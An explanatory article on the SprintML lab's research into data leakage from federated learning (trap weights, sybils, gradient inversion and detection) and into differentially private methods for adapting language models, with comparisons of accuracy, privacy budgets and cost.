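# The SprintML lab's research on privacy in federated learning and in adapting language models to private data

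## The lab and the ideas its papers rely on

SprintML is a research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. Its two leaders, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, study how machine learning models leak the data used to build them and how to prevent this, as well as related problems such as model theft. The name stands for "Secure, Private, Robust, Interpretable, and Trustworthy Machine Learning" (Koltermann, *Our new Faculty*, 2023). Boenisch and Dziedzic joined CISPA on 1 September 2023 and founded the group together.

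The pair's best-known papers are older than the lab. Dziedzic was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city, from September 2020 to September 2023, and belonged to Nicolas Papernot's CleverHans Lab. Boenisch took her doctorate at Freie Universität Berlin while working at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research, and CISPA dates her fellowship under Papernot to 2022 and 2023. Their first attack paper on federated learning, *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021), lists all six authors at the Vector Institute, although Boenisch was still a doctoral student. The same six people wrote the follow-up attack paper of 2023. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), on private prompts, also came from Toronto. Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues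 wrote *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) entirely at CISPA.

In 2025 Boenisch won a European Research Council Starting Grant worth about €1.5 million over five years, as Theobald reported in *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models* (2025). The grant funds Privacy4FMs, a project that aims for privacy guarantees covering both a large model's original training and its later adaptation to a task.

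### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on many users' devices while the raw data stay on those devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where everything a person types would help train a model to predict the next word but includes passwords and private messages.

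Training proceeds in rounds. The server, the central party that runs the process, picks a small number m of the participating users and sends each of them the current model. Each device draws a mini-batch, a small set of records from its own data, runs the model on it and measures the error. From the error the device computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model, which shows how that weight should change to make the error smaller. The device sends the gradient to the server. The server averages the gradients G₁ to Gₘ and moves the weights W a small step in the direction that reduces the error, where η sets the size of the step:

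new W = W − η · (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₘ) / m

Then the next round begins with the new weights. In a common variant called federated averaging, each device takes several such steps before returning its changed weights, and the server averages those instead. This reduces the number of rounds and therefore the communication, which is the main constraint on phones.

McMahan and colleagues based the privacy case for this arrangement on "data minimization", the principle of collecting only what a purpose requires. They pointed out that an update sent to the server can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, and that the server has no reason to keep it after use. In Google's public announcement, *Federated Learning*, McMahan and Ramage (2017) went further and promised smarter models "all while ensuring privacy". They introduced a trial in the company's Android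 keyboard and announced secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server decrypt only the combined update of hundreds or thousands of users.

None of this limits what a single update reveals, because an update that never contains more information than the raw data can still contain all of it. In their 2016 paper, McMahan and colleagues conceded that users must still place some trust in the server, and they gave an example of a complete leak in a footnote. If a model receives text only as word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues expected the summed gradients of denser networks to be harder to attack, though not safe. Boenisch and colleagues challenged that expectation with trap weights, which are model weights that the server sets so that users' gradients reveal single training records.

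### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, supplies the missing limit. It concerns the output of a computation, and asks how much that output could change if one record were absent. Let A be a computation with some randomness in it, such as a training run whose output is a finished model. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible outputs. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

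Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ may swap places, so the limit holds in both directions. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Ignoring δ, at ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so the presence of one person's record can make any given outcome at most 1.11 times as likely as it would be without that record. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981. Researchers describe results at both ends of this range as "differentially private". *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) calls a single-digit budget modest, although such a budget can allow a factor in the thousands. However, ε is only an upper bound. A model with a budget of 8 may leak far less than the formula permits, and only experiments with actual attacks can show how much less.

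The second number, δ, allows for a small probability that the ε limit fails. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below 1 divided by the number of records, because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of about that size.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as "one record". For Abadi and colleagues, who trained image classifiers, a record was one image with its label. Hanke and colleagues call two datasets neighbours when one has a single data point more than the other, and in adapting a language model such a point is typically one text, perhaps with a label. Neither definition mentions people, so somebody who contributes ten emails to a training set gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. With ε = 0.1 per email and δ = 0, each email can change the probability of an output by a factor of at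 most e^0.1, and these factors multiply to a limit of e^1, or about 2.7, for all ten. In federated learning, a designer can instead treat everything on one user's device as the unit, which is a much stronger promise at the same ε. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in 2025, warn that two guarantees with identical ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ.

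They also warn that differential privacy protects only what a computation releases. It does not protect the data while somebody collects, stores and analyses them, so whoever runs the computation sees the records in full. This limit is relevant to everything the lab later studied.

### DPSGD and PATE

Two algorithms dominate private machine learning, and the lab's methods build on both.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), as Abadi and colleagues describe it, changes the ordinary training loop. At each step, the algorithm draws a random sample of records and computes a separate gradient for each one. It clips any gradient longer than a chosen threshold C by shrinking it to length C, which limits how far any one record, however unusual, can move the model. It then sums the resulting gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, divides by the expected sample size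 and updates the weights. The noise is large enough to obscure any one record's contribution, but the model can still learn what many records have in common.

Every step uses some of the privacy budget, and a procedure called the accountant tracks the total. Abadi and colleagues work through a run of 10,000 steps, each on 1 percent of the data, with a fixed amount of noise and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, and their new accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. The difference comes entirely from a better proof, so a reported ε depends on what researchers can prove about an algorithm as well as how the algorithm behaves.

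DPSGD computes a separate gradient for every record, which takes more memory and computing time than computing one gradient for the whole batch. Clipping and noise also usually make the model less accurate. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the results as highly sensitive to the clipping threshold, the amount of noise, the learning rate, the batch size and the activation function.

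PATE, or Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, leaves the training loop unchanged. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), some years before Boenisch and Dziedzic came to work with Papernot in Toronto. The owner of the private data splits them into parts that do not overlap and trains one model, a "teacher", on each part. The teachers then vote on a label for each example in a public dataset. The algorithm counts the votes for every possible label, adds random noise to each count and outputs only the label with the highest noisy total. A "student" model trains on the public examples with these labels, and the owner releases only the student.

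PATE protects privacy by splitting the private data among the teachers, so each record can influence only one teacher, and removing it can move at most one vote from one label to another. Suppose 180 of 200 teachers vote "positive" and 20 vote "negative". One changed vote makes no difference, the noise will hardly ever alter the winner, and the answer uses little of the privacy budget. With a vote of 101 to 99, a single record could tip the result. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) therefore let the algorithm withhold an answer when the teachers lack a clear consensus, and replaced the original noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. Each label uses some of the privacy budget, so the student gets a fixed number of them. Once the student is trained, people can query it without limit or inspect its weights without using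 any more of the budget. PATE requires public data for the teachers to label and enough private data to split among them.

### Membership inference

The standard attack for testing whether such protection works is membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a candidate record was in the data used to train or prompt a model. A correct guess can itself do harm. If the dataset consists of patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. Attackers usually rely on the model's confidence. Duan and colleagues, for instance, submit a candidate text to a prompted model and check the probability it assigns to the correct label, which they assume will be higher for texts in the prompt.

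Differential privacy limits how well any attack of this kind can work, since D and D′ are the dataset with the record and the dataset without it. If δ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly says "member" for 1 percent of absent records can recognise at most about 1.1 percent of the records that are present at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, so the formal guarantee alone barely restricts this attacker.

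Researchers commonly measure an attack's success by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of correctly identified members against the rate of non-members mistaken for members. AUC equals the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0. Because AUC is an average, it can hide a serious leak that affects few people. An attack that identifies 1 percent of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.505.

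### Ways of adapting a language model

From 2023 the group applied these tools to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). An organisation that wants a model for its own task, such as sorting customer complaints, usually adapts a pretrained one with a smaller set of its own data. Those data are often more sensitive than the original training text.

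The simplest adaptation is a discrete prompt, ordinary text that the user puts before each query. It normally contains an instruction and a few worked examples, such as a film review followed by the word "positive". The model's weights do not change. To improve the prompt, people try different examples and keep those that work best.

A language model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a series of extra vectors, added at the input, that need not correspond to any token. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model does well on the task. Prefix tuning does the same with vectors added at every layer of the network.

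LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, works within the layers. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. Full fine-tuning instead trains the original weights, either all of them or those in the last few layers.

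Hanke and colleagues give rough sizes for the smaller methods, and the amount of access that each method requires follows from how it works.

| Adaptation | What changes | Usual size relative to the model | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete prompt | The text before the query | No trained parameters | The provider's service is enough |
| Soft prompt | Vectors at the input | Under 1% | Weights |
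| Prefix tuning | Vectors at every layer | Under 1% | Weights |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | Under 10% | Weights |
| Full fine-tuning | The original weights | Up to 100% | Weights |

The last column depends on whether gradients are available. Anyone with an open model's weights can use DPSGD for all four trained adaptations by computing gradients, clipping them and adding noise. PromptDPSGD, from the Toronto paper, does this for soft prompts and prefixes. The closed-model providers that Duan and colleagues looked at in 2023 returned text, and sometimes probabilities, but no gradients. That left discrete prompts, for which the same paper used PATE's noisy vote in a method named PromptPATE.

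## 2021 to 2023: recovering users' data from federated learning

In 2021, researchers already knew that gradients could leak training data, but the known attacks were slow and worked only on small batches. In the usual method, which Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, the attacker starts from a random image and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the image to bring that gradient closer to the one the user sent. After thousands of steps, the result may resemble the user's image, but it may not, because different batches can produce nearly identical gradients. When Boenisch and colleagues ran a leading version of this attack on a seven-layer network, it took an average of 63 minutes per 32-by-32-pixel image on a high-end graphics processor.

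According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023), such attacks worked under realistic conditions only on batches of fewer than 32 small images, and failed on even a single high-resolution photograph. Large batches and secure aggregation therefore looked like effective protection. Boenisch and Dziedzic's group in Toronto did not need to search for the input, because in some networks the gradient contains it.

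### How a gradient contains its input

In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the input values and adds a constant called the bias. A function called ReLU then leaves a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For an input x, weights w and bias b, the neuron's output is

y = max(0, w·x + b)

Let L be the model's error, and suppose that w·x + b is positive, so that y = w·x + b. Raising b by a small amount raises y by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y. Raising one of the weights raises y by that amount times the input value that the weight multiplies, so the gradient for the weights is ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · x. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the unknown ∂L/∂y:

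x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

The user sends the weight and bias gradients to the server as an ordinary part of training. In the first layer of the network, for example, a record of (0.2, 0.7) and a bias gradient of 0.5 give a weight gradient of 0.5 × (0.2, 0.7) = (0.1, 0.35). The server can divide the weight gradient by 0.5 to recover the user's record exactly.

A batch usually hides individual records because the device averages their gradients. If a second record, (0.6, 0.1), also activates the neuron with a bias gradient of 0.5, the division gives (0.4, 0.4), a blend of the two. A record for which w·x + b is negative adds nothing to the blend. ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero for that record, and a tiny change in the weights leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero. If w·x + b is negative for 99 of 100 records at some neuron, only the remaining record contributes to the average gradient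 there. Averaging divides that record's weight and bias gradients by 100, but the factor cancels in the division, so the server recovers the record exactly.

This happens even in networks that nobody has tampered with. Boenisch and colleagues gave a network 1,000 neurons in its first layer, set the weights at random and computed gradients on batches of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Only 4.4 percent of the active neurons isolated a single photograph, but together they revealed 21.8 percent of the batch. A server could have collected these photographs while following the protocol. Training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raised the recoverable share from 5 to 17 percent over 30 passes through the data.

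### Trap weights

A dishonest server can make isolation far more common because it chooses the weights it sends out. To create trap weights, the server picks a random half of each neuron's weights and gives them negative values drawn from a normal distribution. The other half get the same values with the sign reversed, multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1 and shuffled. The input values lie between 0 and 1, so the negative half usually outweighs the positive half and the neuron outputs zero. Only a record whose large values fall on the positive weights activates it. Every neuron has its own random pattern, so different neurons isolate different records.

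If s is too low, no record activates any neuron, and if it is too high, many records activate each one. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour images, recovery was highest at 0.95, falling to zero at 0.8 and to under 1 percent at 0.98. The server can find a good value with a single batch of similar data. It can also use the records that leak by accident in the first round, or a public dataset with the same dimensions, although recovery drops somewhat if that dataset is a poor match. For photographs of house numbers, recovery was 26 percent with a value tuned on CIFAR10 and 40 percent with the best value.

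The table gives the share of records that Boenisch and colleagues recovered without any error from batches of 100, using 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR10 (small colour images) | 25.5% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25.4% | 65.4% |

The extraction takes milliseconds. For the film reviews, the server recovers the vectors that represent the tokens and looks up each token in its own table. According to the paper's abstract, the attack recovers "more than 50%" of ImageNet records from batches of 100, which is consistent with the 57.9 percent recovered in a run with 3,000 neurons. Larger layers and smaller batches, both of which the server can request, help the attacker.

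Averaging gradients over many batches makes users' data harder to recover. With 20 MNIST batches, recovery dropped from 54 percent to 2 percent. Federated averaging gave no such protection when the model was a fully connected network. With 50 CIFAR10 images per user, the server recovered 58 percent of the images after one pass over the local data and 62 percent after five.

Most image models start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, rather than with a fully connected layer. To attack these models, the server sets some filters to copy the picture unchanged and puts the trap weights in the first fully connected layer after them. This makes the attack more fragile. Many standard designs contain pooling layers, which shrink the picture, and the group's reconstructions from two such designs came out compressed. Local training also damages the copying filters.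 On ImageNet, the distance between original and reconstruction rose from 0.0014 after one local pass to 139 after two.

### Secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) attacked federated learning that combines secure aggregation with differential privacy. A careful operator might use this combination because averaging defeats trap weights and differential privacy adds further protection.

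There are three ways to add the noise. In central DP, users clip their gradients and the server adds noise to them. A dishonest server can read the gradients first, or leave the noise out. In local DP, each user adds enough noise for their own protection, with a standard deviation of σc, where c is the clipping threshold and σ sets the noise level. This works against any server, but the noise of all the users accumulates and the model becomes much less accurate. Distributed DP is a compromise. Each user adds only a share of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees nothing but the sum. With M participants, the standard deviation of one share is

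σc / √(M − 1)

The variances of independent noise add up, so the shares of the M − 1 other participants together have the full standard deviation σc. With 100 other participants, each share has a tenth of that standard deviation.

The attack replaces all but one of the M users in a round with sybils, fake devices that the server registers and controls. The server sends out a model with trap weights, and the sybils return zeros or other values that the server can later subtract. Secure aggregation still works as designed, but after any subtraction the sum contains only the real user's update, with that user's small share of the noise.

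In a simulated round with 50 participants and 20 CIFAR10 images per user, the server could isolate 86.7 percent of the target's images when all the other participants were sybils, according to the paper's table (the text gives 95 percent). It could isolate 40 percent with nine other honest users in the round, and none with 39. The isolated images are still noisy, but trap weights let as many as 70 neurons isolate the same record, each with different noise. The server can therefore reduce the noise by grouping similar reconstructions and averaging each group. For text, it replaces each noisy vector with the nearest token in its table, and Boenisch and colleagues could often reconstruct film reviews this way. They also found that clipping protects unevenly because it limits the gradient of a whole layer, so a server that concentrates the error on a few neurons gets clear images from those few.

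The main image experiments used weak noise, with σ = 0.1 and 100 participants. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, one such round has an ε of at least about 90 (at δ = 0.00001) even if all the participants add their shares of the noise, and above 5,000 if only the target does. The images were therefore reconstructed from a system that had almost no formal privacy guarantee even before the attack. At a higher σ, the user would lose the same proportion of the planned noise, but the images would be harder to recognise.

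Boenisch and colleagues argue that a server could realistically plant sybils, citing a study in which Google researchers placed 189 of them alongside real users in the training of Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. The study is good evidence that an operator can do this, but not that an outsider could. The group also considers a few colluding employees a plausible threat, because two or three people can usually approve a change to a company's code. The server would need to misbehave only in occasional rounds, so it could still train a useful model in the others.

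The group blames the server's central position. The server selects the participants and distributes the model, and users cannot check either. Central DP requires users to trust the server, and so does distributed DP, because users must trust that the other participants are real. The group advises users to take part only if they trust the server or can add enough noise locally. Most people cannot add the noise themselves because they do not control the software on their device. A better solution would be a cryptographic protocol that adds the full amount of noise before the server sees the sum, but the group knew of none that was practical for gradients of this size.

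### Whether users can detect trap weights

Trap weights work only if the server is dishonest and users accept the manipulated model. Boenisch and colleagues argue that users cannot reliably detect the manipulation. When s is close to 1, the weights look much like ordinary random ones. A phone takes part in few rounds, so its owner cannot follow how the model develops, and training is too random for anyone to verify that a given change came from other people's data. Poor accuracy does not prove manipulation either, since a federated model may perform badly for users with unusual data.

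Garov and colleagues reply that all the dishonest-server attacks published before theirs are detectable. Their case is strong for trap weights in convolutional networks, because a filter that copies the picture has a single non-zero entry, which never occurs naturally. They divided the largest entry of each first-layer filter by the sum of the others. This ratio was below 0.3 in every ordinarily trained network they examined, but it is infinite for a copying filter. The Toronto group had suggested disguising the attack with random values in the unused filters and constants other than 1 in the copying ones, but a copying filter would still have only one non-zero entry.

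Their other test, D-SNR, checks whether one record dominates the gradient of a whole layer, and they tried it on a different family of attacks. Trap weights isolate records neuron by neuron, so a layer-wide measure could easily miss them. Garov and colleagues did not test plain fully connected networks, which have no filters to inspect. However, trap weights set by the published method are easy to spot there too, because within each neuron every positive weight is exactly s times the size of one of the negative weights. A user who sorted both halves by size would see the constant ratio. An attacker could avoid this by drawing the two halves independently.

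Detection has limits, as Garov and colleagues showed with their attack, SEER. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder on public images, rather than setting weights by hand. After training, the gradient encodes one image from each batch (the brightest, for instance) in a form that only the decoder can read. In a comparison on CIFAR10 batches of 128, SEER recovered an image from 90 percent of the batches, and neither test flagged any of these successes. It also worked without sybils on about half of the rounds in which secure aggregation combined 512 images from eight users. With clipped gradients, its success rate fell from 84 percent at a noise level of 0.005 to zero at 0.01, although Garov and colleagues consider the noise needed to stop the attack impractical.

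### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

The newest work, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026), weakens the objection that the server must be dishonest. A neuron can isolate a record only if a flat boundary separates that record from the rest of the batch, so trap weights cannot isolate records in the middle of the batch. The attack gets around this by subtracting the records it has already recovered. The server starts with the isolated records. For each one, it tries every possible label until the predicted bias gradient matches the observed one, which also confirms that the record is genuine and not a blend. It then computes the record's contribution on its own copy of the model and subtracts it from the batch's gradient. This leaves some neurons with only one unrecovered record, and the process repeats.

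With 1,000 neurons and no manipulation, this recovered 99.7 percent of ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7 percent at 128 and 17.5 percent at 256. When the server can also adjust the biases, recovery exceeds 90 percent for batches of several hundred on many datasets. The attack tends to recover unusual records first, so people with unusual data are the most exposed. The test conditions favoured the attacker. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive tests used a two-layer network with random, untrained weights, although they write of an "honestly trained network". Each user computed a single gradient, and the method does not yet cover federated averaging or networks that begin with convolutional layers.

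Researchers still disagree about which attacker to worry about. *ARES* (2026) assumes a dishonest server and targets large batches without changing the model's architecture. *TIGER* (2026) attacks transformers, the type of network behind language models. It assumes a server that follows the protocol, because users who can audit the model may notice manipulation. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes other attacks that keep the older search method and improve it with image generators, which supply knowledge of what real pictures look like.

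In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider a fully compromised server unrealistic in most cases and study attacks by other participants instead. In their attack, one client sends manipulated updates to reconstruct its peers' data, which suggests that trusting the server is not enough. Neither the usual defences against sabotage nor adding noise on the users' side reliably prevented the attack, and a badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 percent.

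Some changes to the model would easily block trap weights. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU, lets every record through to some degree, so no neuron isolates a single record, and pooling blurs what the server extracts. But Boenisch and colleagues note that the server chooses the architecture, and a dishonest server will not choose these changes.

Trusted hardware addresses that problem more directly. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot easily inspect or alter. It can prove to a user's phone which program it is running, through a procedure called attestation, and the phone can refuse to send its update to any other program. Boenisch and colleagues expect such hardware to prevent the server from manipulating the model, and suggest publishing the shared model so that users can check that they all received the same one. If the sealed program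 also added the noise, central DP would no longer depend on the operator's honesty. However, attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware through side channels, such as timing, and even an unmanipulated model leaks some records to anyone who sees the individual gradients.

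## 2023 to 2025: adapting language models to private data

After its work on attacks against federated learning, Boenisch and Dziedzic's group turned to the private data that organisations put into language-model prompts. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, which Duan and colleagues presented at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, describes an attack on such prompts and two methods for learning prompts with differential privacy.

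### Membership inference on prompts

To test their attack, Duan and colleagues built 100 prompts for Babbage, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3, each containing one private example. For every prompt, they submitted that example and 50 others from the same dataset, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct labels. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia extracts sorted by topic, the average AUC was 0.84, which means the example in the prompt ranked above about 42 of the 50 others on average.

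*On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, a companion paper by Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), compared prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-2 at equal accuracy. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the attack on four-example prompts had an AUC of 0.72. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the attack identified 13.7 percent of the prompt examples and 0.2 percent of the fine-tuning examples. The smaller of two GPT-2 models leaked more than the larger.

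The attack works only if the attacker already has the exact text of the candidate example and the service returns probabilities, which Anthropic's Claude did not do at the time.

### PromptDPSGD

The first of the two private methods trains a soft prompt with DPSGD. The data owner places the prompt in front of each private text and computes a gradient only for the prompt, so the model stays fixed. A ten-token soft prompt for RoBERTa, a small open model, has fewer than 10,000 trainable numbers, compared with 125 million in the model.

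With ε = 8, the soft prompt scored 92.3 percent on SST2, against 95.6 percent without privacy. On MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 75.2 percent against 82.5. Private LoRA did better on both tasks, with 93.0 and 82.9 percent. Duan and colleagues also compare the soft prompt with private full fine-tuning, which scored only 85.9 percent on SST2. In their appendix, however, full fine-tuning scored 91.9 percent at ε = 3, a stricter setting that requires more noise. More noise should not improve a model, so the 85.9 percent probably reflects poor settings, and the comparison makes the soft prompt look better than it should.

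### PromptPATE

The second method, for closed models, applies PATE to discrete prompts. The data owner divides private examples among 200 prompts, each of which turns the same language model into a different teacher. The teachers label up to 500 public texts by a noisy vote, and the texts that receive a label become candidates for the final prompt. The owner tests each candidate's accuracy on other newly labelled public texts and releases the best one. The released prompt contains a public text and its label, but no private text.

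Each vote has two stages. In the paper's SST2 settings for GPT-3, the algorithm first adds slight noise (standard deviation 1) to the larger count of teacher votes and compares the result with a threshold of 180. If 190 teachers call a public sentence positive and 10 call it negative, the noisy count might be 190.6, which passes. The algorithm then adds stronger noise (standard deviation 20) to both counts and picks the label with the higher total. Noise of −14 and +23, for example, gives totals of 176 and 33, so the sentence gets the label "positive". A sentence that splits the teachers 120 to 80 fails the first check and gets no label.

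Duan and colleagues' main result is for SST2 with GPT-3 Curie, a larger model than Babbage. According to their abstract, PromptPATE reached 92.7 percent with ε = 0.147 and δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 95.2 percent for the best non-private prompt. In their results table, however, the 92.7 percent score comes from a run with ε = 0.154 that used IMDB film reviews as the public texts. The run with ε = 0.147 used public sentences from SST2 itself and reached 92.3 percent. The difference hardly matters, especially since each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points because the group tested on only 300 sentences to save money. With an instruction and no examples, the model scored 82.0 percent.

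PromptPATE lost more accuracy on harder tasks. On DBpedia, with news articles as the public texts, its accuracy was 74.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent without privacy. Membership inference attacks on the released prompts did about as well as chance, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52.

The budgets could be this small only because the teachers usually agreed, and clear votes use little of the budget. A single threshold check with so little noise has a worst-case ε of nearly 5 by the standard formula. Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers may agree so often because they are all the same language model with different prompts.

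Part of PromptPATE's gain over a bare instruction may come from having any well-formed example in the prompt, because Duan and colleagues did not include a control for this. Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023) did include one in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*. They had Babbage write its own examples from an instruction, without any private data. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, this raised accuracy from 47.9 to 68.0 percent, almost as high as the 69.3 percent with real private examples. On DBpedia, the model's own examples gave only 60.4 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for private ones at ε = 1.

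PromptPATE also requires the data owner to send every teacher prompt, with its private examples, to the model's provider. Duan and colleagues acknowledged this and assumed the provider was trustworthy. They suggested companies could rely on contracts until computing on encrypted data became practical.

### Who sees the data

Three other groups published private prompting methods in 2023. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) presents DP-ICL, which takes a noisy vote among the teachers on every question a user asks, so the privacy budget limits how many questions it can answer. For longer answers, DP-ICL counts the words in the teachers' responses, privately selects frequent ones and prompts the model to write an answer from them.

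Tang and colleagues' method, DP-FewShotGen, produces artificial examples instead. For each token, teachers with different private examples predict what comes next, and the algorithm combines their predictions, adding noise. A model can then answer any number of questions with the finished examples in its prompt.

*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which an open model on the data owner's machine writes an instruction, again by noisy votes on each token. The owner sends only this prompt to a closed model. The noise is necessary because an earlier, non-private version of the method copied training examples such as "actor Michel Serrault" into its prompts. At ε = 8, one prompt still contained "the movie was a disaster", which is close to a training sentence that has "is" instead of "was", though such a common phrase need not come from any single record.

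Hanke and colleagues compared these methods with PromptPATE in 2024. They distinguish three parties: the provider of a closed model, the data owner who adapts it, and the user who sends queries. For example, a hospital might own the patient records, while a doctor elsewhere asks about a new patient. Data can leak to the provider, who may see the owner's training data or the user's queries, and to the user, who may learn about the training data from the answers.

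| Method | Training data to provider | Queries to provider | Training data to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-ICL | Exposed | Exposed | Limited by DP |
| PromptPATE | Exposed | Exposed | Limited by DP |
| DP-FewShotGen, closed model only | Exposed | Exposed | Limited by DP |
| DP-FewShotGen, local open model writes the examples | Limited by DP | Exposed | Limited by DP |
| DP-OPT | Limited by DP | Exposed | Limited by DP |
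| Private training of a local open model | None | None | Limited by DP |

The criticism applies to the group's own work, since Boenisch and Dziedzic had helped develop PromptPATE a year earlier. It is not entirely fair to the methods as their inventors presented them, because Wu and colleagues aimed to stop malicious users, and Tang and colleagues proposed using an open model when the provider is not trusted. But a company that reads "ε = 0.15" could easily conclude that its records are safe from everybody, even though the provider has received them in full.

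Hanke and colleagues raise a more practical objection to DP-OPT. A data owner who can run a capable open model locally could train that model privately and answer queries with it, without involving a provider. The data owner would still see the user's queries.

### Accuracy and cost in 2024

Hanke and colleagues also tested the methods on four classification tasks: SST2, Trec (sorting questions into six types), Mpqa (judging whether short phrases are positive or negative) and Disaster (deciding whether a sentence concerns a disaster). The table shows some of their results in percent, with the estimated combined cost of adaptation and 10,000 SST2 queries.

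| Method and model | SST2 | Trec | Mpqa | Disaster | Average | ε | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA, Vicuna 7B (open) | 94.8 | 97.3 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 90.3 | 8 | $14.58 |
| Private LoRA, Llama 3 8B (open) | 96.0 | 96.8 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 90.2 | 8 | $28.38 |
| Private LoRA, RoBERTa Large (open) | 93.6 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 | 8 | $3.85 |
| PromptDPSGD, RoBERTa Large (open) | 92.3 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 8 | $7.99 |
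| PromptPATE, Claude 2.1 (closed) | 95.7 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 71.0 | 84.5 | under 0.3 | $53.60 |
| DP-OPT, GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 92.2 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 8 | $8.10 |
| DP-ICL, GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 95.9 | 16.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 8 | $138.00 |
| DP-FewShotGen, GPT-3 Babbage (closed) | 72.8 | 51.3 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 64.2 | 8 | $1.96 |

From these and similar results, Hanke and colleagues concluded that open models are "strictly preferable" because adapting them is more private, more accurate and cheaper. The averages support this, but the individual results are more mixed. On SST2, the best open model scores only 0.1 points above GPT-4 Turbo and 0.3 above Claude. On Mpqa, Claude beats every open model they tested, the best of which reached 88.2 percent.

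Much of the difference in the averages comes from Trec. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2 percent on it, about the same as random guessing among six question types. Hanke and colleagues attribute the low score to OpenAI's interface, which returned probabilities for only 20 possible tokens, compared with 100 for GPT-3, so the correct label was often missing. Without Trec, the averages are 85.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, 86.3 for Claude and 88.0 for Vicuna.

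Hanke and colleagues also used different privacy budgets: an ε below 0.3 for PromptPATE, because its accuracy stopped improving beyond that point, and an ε of 8 for private LoRA. In their appendix, LoRA on Vicuna at ε = 0.3 scores 91.9 percent on SST2, 87.6 on Trec, 64.4 on Mpqa and 73.6 on Disaster. The average is 79.4 percent, five points below PromptPATE on Claude. LoRA overtakes PromptPATE only at an ε of about 0.7, where it averages 85.6 percent. LoRA does better in the paper's own comparison at small budgets because that comparison uses PromptPATE on the much weaker GPT-3 Babbage.

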